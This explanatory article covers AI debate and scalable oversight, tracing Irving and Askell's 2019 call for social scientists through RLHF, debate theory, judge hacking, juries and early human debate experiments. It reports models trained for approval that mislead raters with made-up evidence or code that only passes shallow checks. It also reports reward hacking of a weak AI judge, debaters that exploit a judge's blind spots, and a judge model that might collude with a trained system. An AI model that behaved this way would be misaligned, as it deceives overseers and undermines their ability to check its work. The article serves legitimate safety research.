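# The argument that scalable oversight research needs experimental social scientists

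## Debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors

In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, researchers at the AI company OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the effort to make AI systems safe needed psychologists and other experimental social scientists as well as computer scientists. The field of AI safety studies how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people want. Most of its researchers work on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Irving and Askell pointed out that many of the field's plans rely on people to answer questions or grade the machine's work, and that nobody yet knew how well people would do this.

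The argument centers on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers proposed debate because the usual way of training AI systems on human opinion has a weakness that gets worse as the systems improve.

### Learning from human ratings

The ordinary way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a language model that simply continued whatever text it received, into one that followed instructions. After some preliminary training on answers that people had written, the method has three steps:

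1. People compare outputs. A team of 40 contractors read several answers to the same prompt and ranked them.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model trains against the reward model: it produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well.

The third step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model now took the place of the contractors. Contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

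RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, so when raters can't tell a good answer from a merely convincing one, it pushes the model towards convincing ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 readers three minutes each time to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story, and compared the model before and after RLHF. On questions that both versions got wrong, the readers accepted 41% of the answers before training and 65% after it. In a parallel test with computer programs, the rate at which students approved faulty code rose by 18 percentage points. The models had barely improved at either task. They had learned to pick out or make up supporting evidence for their answers about the stories, and to write code that passed the simple checks a hurried student would think of.

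The models were small and the raters had limited time, so the size of the effect may be different in other settings. But training the models for approval was enough to produce it, without Wen and colleagues instructing them to deceive anyone.

Askell had described the general worry in a 2018 talk in London, using the example of an AI system that controls a large set of industrial robots. A person could tell whether one robot's small movement had the intended result, but Askell doubted that she could tell whether the robots as a group were doing a good job. As AI systems grow stronger, more of their work becomes hard to judge in this way, and the human ratings that RLHF relies on become less accurate as more depends on them.

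One response is to replace human raters with an AI model, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An early example was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which the developers wrote a short list of principles and an AI model applied it, replacing human labels for harmful answers. AI ratings are cheap and quick to collect, but the underlying difficulty remains because AI judges make mistakes too. Some of these mistakes are systematic, meaning that the judge makes them predictably on a certain kind of answer, so asking again does not average them out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. The scores rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the stronger model had learned which wrong answers the judge would accept.

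### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided, and also to the problem these methods address. Its meaning has shifted slightly over time. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a 2016 definition concerned how to make good use of limited human supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work cites, which concerns how to supervise systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The field is still at the research stage. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

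Most of the proposals use AI to help the supervisor. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) motivates debate by ordering tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block, which an AI system can learn by imitation. Next are tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, which suit RLHF. In harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right because the flaw is too subtle, but might see the flaw if someone pointed it out. That criticism may itself be mistaken, in which case someone has to point out the mistake, and so on. In a debate, two opposing AI systems point out the flaws in each other's claims.

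Debate is one of several related methods. In another, iterated amplification, people break a hard question into easier ones and an AI system learns to give answers consistent with the breakdown. Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate began as a variant of iterated amplification in which the exchange of arguments breaks down the question. Irving and Askell discussed only debate so they could cover it in depth, and expected what researchers learned about people in one method to apply in part to the others.

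### How debate works

In the game that Irving and colleagues defined, two AI systems, the debaters, see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins, and the verdict is the training signal.

The reward is zero-sum, so a debater gains from exposing its opponent's mistake and gains nothing from going along with it. Neither debater is rewarded for truth itself, but the designers hope honesty will win because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who explains the lie, and over many games both will learn that honesty wins. The debaters train by playing against copies of themselves, much as programs learned Go. After training, the system can answer users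 without a debate, since it has learned to open with a defensible answer.

Irving and Askell illustrated the game with the example of choosing a holiday. A traveller asks an AI assistant where to go and acts as the judge. The traveller has preferences about destinations but knows little about most of them. One debater, Red, answers Alaska, and the other, Blue, answers Bali. The traveller likes the sound of Bali, so Blue would win if the debate ended there.

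Red then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. The traveller, who is judging the debate, had not thought of that and now favours Alaska. Blue replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which the traveller had not known. Red can think of nothing more to add, and Bali wins. Because the judge's opinion can change in this way, as it did twice here, the game stops when a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

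The debate left out nearly everything one might say about Alaska and Bali. Red could have said that Bali is too hot. Blue would have answered that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red could then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue would have replied that it is January. Red could also have brought up jet lag or the length of the flight. All the possible statements and replies form a tree. The question is the root, every statement opens new branches, and a single debate, which is all the traveller reads, follows one path from the root to a tip. The full case for Bali is the whole tree, which grows so fast that with only five things to say at each of four turns there are already 625 possible debates.

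One line of argument can be enough to judge a debate because the debaters, who are each trying to win, chose it. A position is lost for Red if Blue wins from there when both sides play as well as they can. This can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. On Red's turn, the position is lost only if every statement Red could make leads to a lost position, while on Blue's turn it is lost if Blue has at least one reply that leads to one. So if a Red who plays perfectly raises the passport objection and still loses, the objections about the heat, the jet lag and the flight would have lost too, because Red would have chosen any that could win. The traveller doesn't need to hear them. Irving and colleagues compared this to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the result of one game is some evidence about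 which moves were good. In an idealised mathematical version of debate, this structure lets a judge with modest abilities settle questions far too large to check directly.

This makes debate in the technical sense unlike an ordinary discussion, in which people learn from one another and change their positions. If Red had answered the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, Red should have lost, because the switch concedes that Alaska was not the best answer. Askell gave a milder example about buying a bicycle. If hills matter most to the buyer, and one debater points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills, the other debater's best move is to concede.

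The inference from one path to the whole tree depends on the debaters' skill and on the judge's verdict at the end of the path. If Red overlooks the best objection, it loses for a reason unrelated to Bali's merits. Irving and Askell accepted that answers would get worse if debaters were bad at predicting which arguments would win, but they hoped that misleading the judge would still be a losing strategy when the two sides were evenly matched. The verdict can also be wrong. If the traveller mistakes expedited passport service for a scam, Red wins with an objection that has a good answer, and training rewards Red for making it.

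### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers need a baseline to find out whether debate helps a judge. They usually use consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced at New York University in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge sees the same question and the same two answers as in a debate, but can question only a single adviser, the consultant, before deciding. The consultant has to argue for one answer, assigned at random, so half the time it is the wrong one. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance so that judges received as much argument per round as in a debate. Consultancy removes the opponent, so a difference in the judges' accuracy shows what the opponent contributes.

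The design also resembles what people already do with AI systems. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person who cannot check the facts has to rate the output of a single expert who may not be trustworthy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the design too and name four earlier studies that adopted it.

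Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat. A real assistant may be right much more than half the time, while the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of all sessions by design, which lowers the judge's accuracy. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called consultancy probably a weak baseline and added a second one, in which the judge answers the question alone. If debate beats consultancy, hearing a second AI system helps protect the judge against a misleading first one. But the judge has gained from listening to AI systems only if debate also beats the unaided judge.

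### The 2019 thesis

Irving and Askell argue that training AI systems through debate is safe only if human judges can tell honest arguments from misleading ones. They think only experiments on people can show whether judges can do this, so AI safety needs researchers who know how to run such experiments.

The argument has four premises:

1. **Debate is only as good as its judge.** Debaters learn whatever wins the verdict. With a judge who rewards bad arguments, the training produces systems that are good at making them.
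2. **Existing knowledge does not say how good people are.** People can follow reasoning they could not have produced, and they also have biases that a skilled debater could use. Nobody could say in 2019 which would matter more in a debate between strong AI systems.
3. **Experiments on people can find out.** The language models of 2019 could not hold a serious debate, but people could play the debaters as well as the judge.
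4. **Running these experiments takes training that machine-learning researchers mostly lack.** The work calls for careful experimental design and a knowledge of how people think.

Irving and Askell wrote that their own lack of experience outside machine learning kept them from specifying all the experiments they needed. They hoped for recruits from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, and from the neighbouring fields of neuroscience and law. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists to work on the problem full time.

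The four premises are not equally secure. The first follows almost directly from the rules of debate. The second would fail if psychologists had already studied something close enough to debate judging, because AI researchers could then use the existing results instead of commissioning new experiments. The third requires that findings about human debaters still hold for machines that know more and are not reluctant to lie. The fourth concerns the division of labour, and it could be false even if the other three are true, for instance if computer scientists could easily learn experimental methods.

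All four rest on the assumption that human judgement will remain the standard, either directly or through a model that imitates it. Irving kept this assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-wrote from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to call a system safe. Its list of unproven assumptions includes "good human input", meaning that human answers, or simulated ones, reward correct answers reliably enough.

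## What the safety of debate assumes about the judge

The mathematical argument for debate assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Since 2018, theorists have tried to work out how much of the argument still holds when the judge is sometimes wrong. The answer depends more on whether a debater can find out where the judge errs than on how often the judge errs.

### What debate can do with a perfect judge

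Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and worked out which questions a debate before that program could settle. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

Such a program can answer the questions in a class called P on its own. With help from one adviser of unlimited ability, it can also answer those in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a proof short enough for a polynomial-time program to check. One such question is whether a 600-digit number has a factor below some limit. Finding the factor can be extremely hard, but once the adviser produces it, the program only has to divide. Irving and colleagues matched NP to the tasks that suit RLHF, such as the robot's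 backflip.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably far more, though nobody has proved that it includes more. One question in PSPACE is who wins from a given Go position if both sides play perfectly and the number of moves is capped. A single sequence of moves doesn't prove the answer, because the loser might have replied differently.

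With one adviser, the answer to a question q is yes if there is a statement x for which the judge's verdict H(q, x) is yes. With two debaters, the first wins if there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) is yes for every reply y the opponent could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, so for each such problem there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

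Irving and colleagues illustrated this by counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,500 primes below one million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. Alice also has to say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. Her two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up.

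The judge in this proof gets every addition and the final test right. A judge who got the final test wrong would declare Alice the winner, regardless of the previous 20 rounds. The theorem also allows the mathematician to choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas an AI developer has to work with the people available. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy. It gave them hope that human supervision need not be the limiting factor for a system trained by debate, but they left experiments to show whether people could do the judge's job.

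The theorem also makes strong demands on the debaters, who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Later theory has mostly worked on these demands:

- Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of such debates to study when honesty is the better strategy.
- In the 2018 scheme the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and the system could not behave randomly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that can take exponentially many. These protocols also cover systems with random behaviour.
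- The same three researchers went on to propose prover-estimator debate in 2025, as a defence against obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can efficiently find.

Even with a sound protocol, training may not arrive at optimal play. *When Debate Fails* describes an attempt to train language-model agents in prover-estimator debate, in which one player, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the other's claims. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than becoming honest.

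### How little the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the question and transcript together, and still be sure of deciding correctly.

Their main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says does not follow. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it, then checks whether the result follows from those values. Identifying one step out of s takes about log₂ s bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits. That is about 13 bits for a computation of 1,000 steps and 23 for one of a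 million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which the number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't read far fewer bits than this, because reading ℓ bits one after another can lead to at most 2^ℓ different places in the input. A judge who read fewer than log₂ n bits would therefore have to ignore part of an n-bit input that might matter. Choosing the places at random doesn't help much. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs to read around 20.

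The figure of 20 is close to the minimum. If checking the debate in full would take a program about n² steps, the formula gives 43 for the same input. Both numbers are far smaller than a million, which would help keep down the cost of paying judges. But the debaters in these proofs again have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of asking people about their values as an open problem.

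This efficiency also makes the verdict more fragile. Most of the bits only identify which step to check, so the verdict depends on a single check. A judge who reads a whole argument and misunderstands a few steps may still reach the right conclusion, but one who checks only one step and misunderstands it will not.

### The idea of a threshold

People are not perfect judges, but that may not matter if they are good enough. Irving and colleagues used their theorem to argue that there must be some level of judging ability above which the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit. They did not know whether people were above that level.

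In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier, which can make a judge's verdicts better or worse. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points the bias out, an honest debater can do so, and the verdict will be better than the judge's unaided opinion. But if the judge readily accepts misleading evidence for what they already believe and won't listen to explanations of why it is misleading, the best way to win is to supply more of it, and the verdict will be worse. Debate would therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability.

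Irving and Askell called this model "only intuition" and named two ways it could fail. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. The second possibility is more troubling for safety, because a judge could then do well on average in tests and still be open to manipulation on certain subjects.

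Something like this happened in the one experiment in the 2018 paper, although the judge was a small neural network. The network had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two programs debated by taking turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had committed to in advance. The honest side won 88.9% of the time.

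With random pixels, the judge's errors were spread fairly widely across the digits, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably the cause. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit, so the honest one could not show the gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. Debate raised the judge's average accuracy but left it prone to specific errors that a liar could exploit.

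It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the exchange of arguments. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more careful version of the experiment. Consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate, which suggests that having an opponent helps. But debate did only slightly better than showing the judge many random selections of pixels and combining its verdicts.

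### Errors that a debater can look for

Random mistakes by the judge make honest debaters lose some games, but training still favours honesty overall. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the same kind of argument can exploit them and win every time, so training reinforces it.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tried to include such errors in the theory. He modelled the human judge as an oracle, a device that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. The oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones.

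A small ε gives less protection when a debater can choose which step the judge examines. Suppose Alice's case for a true answer has 1,000 steps, each of which the judge can check, and ε is 1%. There may then be ten sound steps that the judge would wrongly reject. A step picked at random would be one of those ten only 1% of the time, but in cross-examination Bob picks the step. If he is dishonest and knows where the ten are, he can choose one and win every time, even though the judge is right about 99% of the steps. A dishonest Alice could also place her one false step where the judge will not notice it.

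Bob can find bad steps by trial and error, without understanding the judge's psychology in advance. If he tries ten different steps over the course of training, he has about a 10% chance of finding at least one bad step. If he tries 100, the chance is about 65%. Each one he finds earns a reward, so he learns to repeat it.

Irving's remedy is to let Bob, who is trying to disprove Alice's claim, overrule the judge on some questions. Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of all questions, and when the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any such fraction of questions.

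In the example, Bob may overwrite ten answers out of 1,000. If Alice's case depends on every step, he can overwrite one and she loses, even though she is right. But suppose she has eleven separate arguments of about 90 steps each, any one of which would be enough. Bob can break at most ten of them, so she wins if the judge answers correctly on the eleventh. The protocol therefore protects against false claims, but it also rejects true ones that have only one line of support.

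The protection also depends on which questions one counts. Irving distinguished the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters would put to them. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. Low error rates in everyday life would then be weak evidence of low error rates in debates. Bob's rule is also far too large to write down. Irving suggested using a frozen copy of Bob to decide, for each question, whether to overrule the judge, and testing the copy on sample questions to check that it did not overrule too often. The copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, and he had no full solution to that.

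Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could decide what ε should be, since many important questions have no independent source of correct answers to compare the human answers with. He also doubted that many true claims would survive the protocol. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The programs relevant to a particular case make up a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overwrite the oracle's answers on all of them, and Alice could no longer use it to prove her point.

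Irving gave two partial answers to the question about ε. The first is to compare ordinary judgements with the better answers that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce. This gives some idea of the error rate, provided one knows which distribution of questions to sample, but it requires experiments on people, as Irving and Askell had argued in 2019. The second, for when such a comparison isn't possible, is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much protection the developer can add without stopping that progress, and if people make more errors than ε allows, the procedure will not reveal it.

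### Judge hacking

Winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, analysed it with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In recursive protocols, debaters zoom in on ever smaller parts of a dispute, as in the prime-counting example. According to Carro and colleagues, the analysis shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. In a February 2026 Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris said that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Zooming in makes a hard question easy enough to judge, but it also gives a dishonest debater some control over which easy question the judge answers.

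Kenton and colleagues, who have worked with actual debates, concluded that judge hacking is to be expected by default with current methods, unless the rules restrict the debaters in some way. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that biases can shift verdicts towards whichever side exploits them.

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposed replacing the single judge with a jury. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is right more often than any one of them, if each is right more than half the time. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more such judges are added.

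This works only if the judges make different mistakes. If all three are wrong on exactly the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, just like a single judge. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that on two thirds of questions each judge is right 90% of the time, while on the remaining third a common bias brings this down to 30%. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the jury gains very little:

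| How the judges err | One judge | Three judges | Very large jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on all questions alike | 70% | 78.4% | approaches 100% |
| On exactly the same questions | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Shared bias on a third of questions | 70% | 72% | approaches 66.7% |
| The same bias, with a debater who always steers to those questions | 30% | 21.6% | approaches 0% |

In the third row, a very large jury does worse than a single judge. Majority voting makes the jury almost certain to give the answer its members tend to favor, even when that answer is wrong. Irving and Askell had already noted in 2019 that, under Condorcet's theorem, adding jurors can make the verdict either more or less accurate.

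The last row matters most for safety. If a debater can choose which questions a jury faces, the jury's average accuracy on random questions is a poor measure of its reliability. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial that juries stay accurate on the worst claims a dishonest debater could reach, not only on average. They left open how to choose diverse jurors, whether jurors should discuss the case, how much weight to give a juror's confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that models are not an easy source of independent votes.

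### What the 2025 safety case leaves to experiment

Buhl and colleagues had to account for human error in a complete argument for trusting a system. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers can't check most of the agent's answers directly, so the argument relies on a hypothetical procedure called M, which would go through the whole tree of possible arguments, with a judge deciding at the end of every branch. M would be impractical to run. The developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

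Theorists can work on the first of these claims, but the second depends partly on people. The developer would need evidence that human verdicts have limited systematic error. Buhl and colleagues suggest getting this evidence from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. In fields without known answers, they could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for familiar biases, but this would miss any bias that nobody has identified. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how much systematic error would be acceptable, which is close to the question Wei Dai asked about ε.

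The sketch also relies on a model that imitates human judges, because people would not have time to decide every debate. The developer would have to show that this model adds little systematic error. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that it might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Tests might show that the model is incapable of this, but that argument could fail once judge models become capable enough.

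Even accurate judges could miss an error spread across several branches. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of the argument. Each part would be acceptable by itself, and a judge who sees only the ends of the branches would not notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination prevents this, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch uses, does not. Irving and colleagues raised a related concern in 2018 about a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time.

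Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They exclude questions involving value judgements. They think moral and emotional bias will be less common in AI research than in other fields, but still expect mistakes in reasoning. They hope that better tools and a better choice of judges will help. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people systematically get wrong, but someone would first have to find out which kinds those are.

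## The 2019 proposal for experiments made up only of people

In 2019, no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so researchers couldn't observe how a human judge would cope with two AI debaters. Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. The idea comes from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction, in which designers test a program they haven't yet built by having a hidden person produce its replies. Irving and Askell saw no need to hide from the judges that both debaters were people.

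At the time, safety researchers worked mostly with video games, robots and small grid-shaped worlds. Irving and Askell suspected that the weaknesses of human judges would show up mainly in conversations about difficult questions, especially questions about values, and people could already have those conversations.

Human debaters are no cleverer than a human judge, but debate is meant for AI systems that are. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested making up for this by showing the debaters something the judge can't see, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". A debater who has seen the evidence stands in for an AI system that has worked out the answer. The judge can't check most of the claims alone, which is roughly the position of a person judging such a system. The debaters are still people, though, so they won't come up with arguments that no person would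 think of.

### Why the winning strategy matters

Each experiment in the programme would address one question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" This is much harder to answer than it looks because it is specifically about the winning strategy.

Suppose 20 people take turns lying to a judge. Nineteen of them win one game in ten, and the twentieth has found a trick that wins nine in ten. On average the liars win 14% of their games, and a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that honesty wins easily. But an AI system trained on the same judge would learn the trick, so safety depends on how well the best liar does.

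Irving and Askell wanted debaters to practise against one another, and researchers to keep the ones who won most often. In every experiment, researchers must therefore train debaters before they measure the judges. If they change the task, they may have to retrain the debaters or find new ones. Even then, there may be a better lie that none of the debaters has thought of.

The experimenter also has to make someone lie. In the full method, each AI system picks its own answer, and both may pick the true one. People might both choose the true answer simply because they prefer to be honest, so Irving and colleagues advised assigning the sides at random. They reasoned that if the honest debater wins against every liar, honesty is the best strategy and training would lead to it. However, no experiment can include every possible liar, so even if experiments find no lie that works, they can't establish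 that none exists.

### Nine criteria for a good task

The task is the question under debate, together with whatever information the debaters and the judge receive. Irving and Askell listed nine things to look for in one:

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The experimenter knows the true answer | Without it, nobody can score the verdicts |
| 2. A false answer is plausible | If the truth is obvious, honesty wins however poor the judge |
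| 3. The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise one could simply ask the judge |
| 4. A full proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise one side can write it out and ignore the other |
| 5. The judge can check some facts | If only the debaters saw a coin land, the judge has nothing to go on |
| 6. There are no "tells" | Tone of voice or hesitation may betray a human liar but not an AI system |
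| 7. Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Researchers will want to compare many versions of debate |
| 8. The task involves a known bias (optional) | Researchers can see whether debate corrects the bias or amplifies it |
| 9. The task is realistic (ideally) | The eventual uses include science, mathematics and ethics |

Several of these criteria conflict. The first two require that a task be neither too hard nor too easy. The third makes the seventh expensive to meet, because few people know far more than the judge, and fewer still can also lie well. People often disagree about the right answer to tasks that involve an ethical bias. Irving and Askell expected to start with artificial tasks, which meet many of the criteria easily, and work towards realistic ones. They also considered spreading the criteria over many experiments, though this risked missing how the difficulties interact.

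Simple gambles can fail the fourth criterion even though they seem suitable as a task. Psychologists have long studied choices such as $2 for certain against a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 40% and $3 otherwise. The biases are well known, and a computer can generate endless new examples. But if the question is which option pays more on average, an honest debater can settle it in one line by showing that the gamble is worth 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20.

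Job applications have a different problem, which is that nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but they may still be usable. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent employers about 5,000 résumés, with typically white or African American names assigned at random, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate before the decision. Most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter, so a researcher could measure the bias without knowing the right answer. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers didn't know they were in an experiment, and judges in a debate would know.

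The first criterion also limits what these experiments can show, because developers want debate for questions that nobody can answer any other way.

### The image debate

The OpenAI researchers tried two kinds of task informally. For the first, they built a website where two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. One debater has to lie about which animal it shows. The judge sees a blank screen, on which the debaters can draw rectangles and describe what is inside them. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge per game, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure is true.

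*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example of a debate about a picture of a puppy. Red, who is honest, marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks a smaller part of the same ear, which looks pointed, and says it is a cat's. Red replies that a pointed ear at that angle would have a head next to it, and there is only brick there. Blue says the animal is behind the bricks. Blue resigns after Red answers that the whole rectangle is the same colour, with no edge where the bricks would cover the animal.

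Neither Red nor Blue had to reveal a pixel. If Red falsely says that a spot is brick-red, Blue can reveal that spot and win. If Blue doesn't reveal it, the judge can take the claim as true. One pixel can therefore support a whole conversation, provided that the players understand the game and the judge can follow it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie against an opponent who knew how to play.

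The honest debater usually won, but perhaps for a reason that wouldn't apply to AI systems. A judge could ask both debaters to name as many details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. The honest debater can look at the picture and list them, while the liar has to invent consistent details quickly. This would expose a human liar nearly every time, but it might not expose an AI system. Irving and Askell held off on a full experiment because they didn't know how to rule out such effects, and they thought existing social science research would help.

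### The expert debates

In the second kind of task, two people who know a subject debate in front of someone who doesn't. The researchers used theoretical computer science, which they knew. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, took part.

One debate was about whether P, the class of questions a program can answer in polynomial time, is probably the same as BPP, in which the program may also make random choices and has a small chance of error. The debaters could cite a snippet of a Wikipedia definition, but not a page that gave the answer. To avoid unintended cues, they wrote the transcript with very little input from a layperson in the room and then showed it to several other laypeople.

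Even the layperson judge decided for the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding, which Irving and Askell say would have been easy to correct. The honest side lost because of a rule that the researchers had introduced to make the test fairer.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit with N on-off inputs has any setting of the inputs that makes its output "true". Trying every setting takes 2^N attempts. Red, the liar, said that a quantum computer needs only about N² steps. Blue answered that the time probably grows exponentially. With 100 inputs, Red's figure is 10,000 steps, while the standard quantum search method needs about 2^50, or roughly 10^15. Nobody has proved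 the answer, so the experiment relied on an expert belief that both debaters shared.

Red and Blue had 3,000 words, and each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. They discussed several side issues before reaching the point that decided the debate. Red's method repeatedly took a little amplitude away from one state of the computer and added the same amount to another. An amplitude is a number whose square gives the probability of finding the computer in that state. Blue used the one allowed quotation to cite the rule that these probabilities always add up to 1.

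A layperson can check the clash with simple numbers. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 satisfy the rule because their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and their squares add up to only 0.98. Red replied that a measurement after each step restores the total. Blue answered that the rule has to hold before the measurement too, and the debate then reached its word limit.

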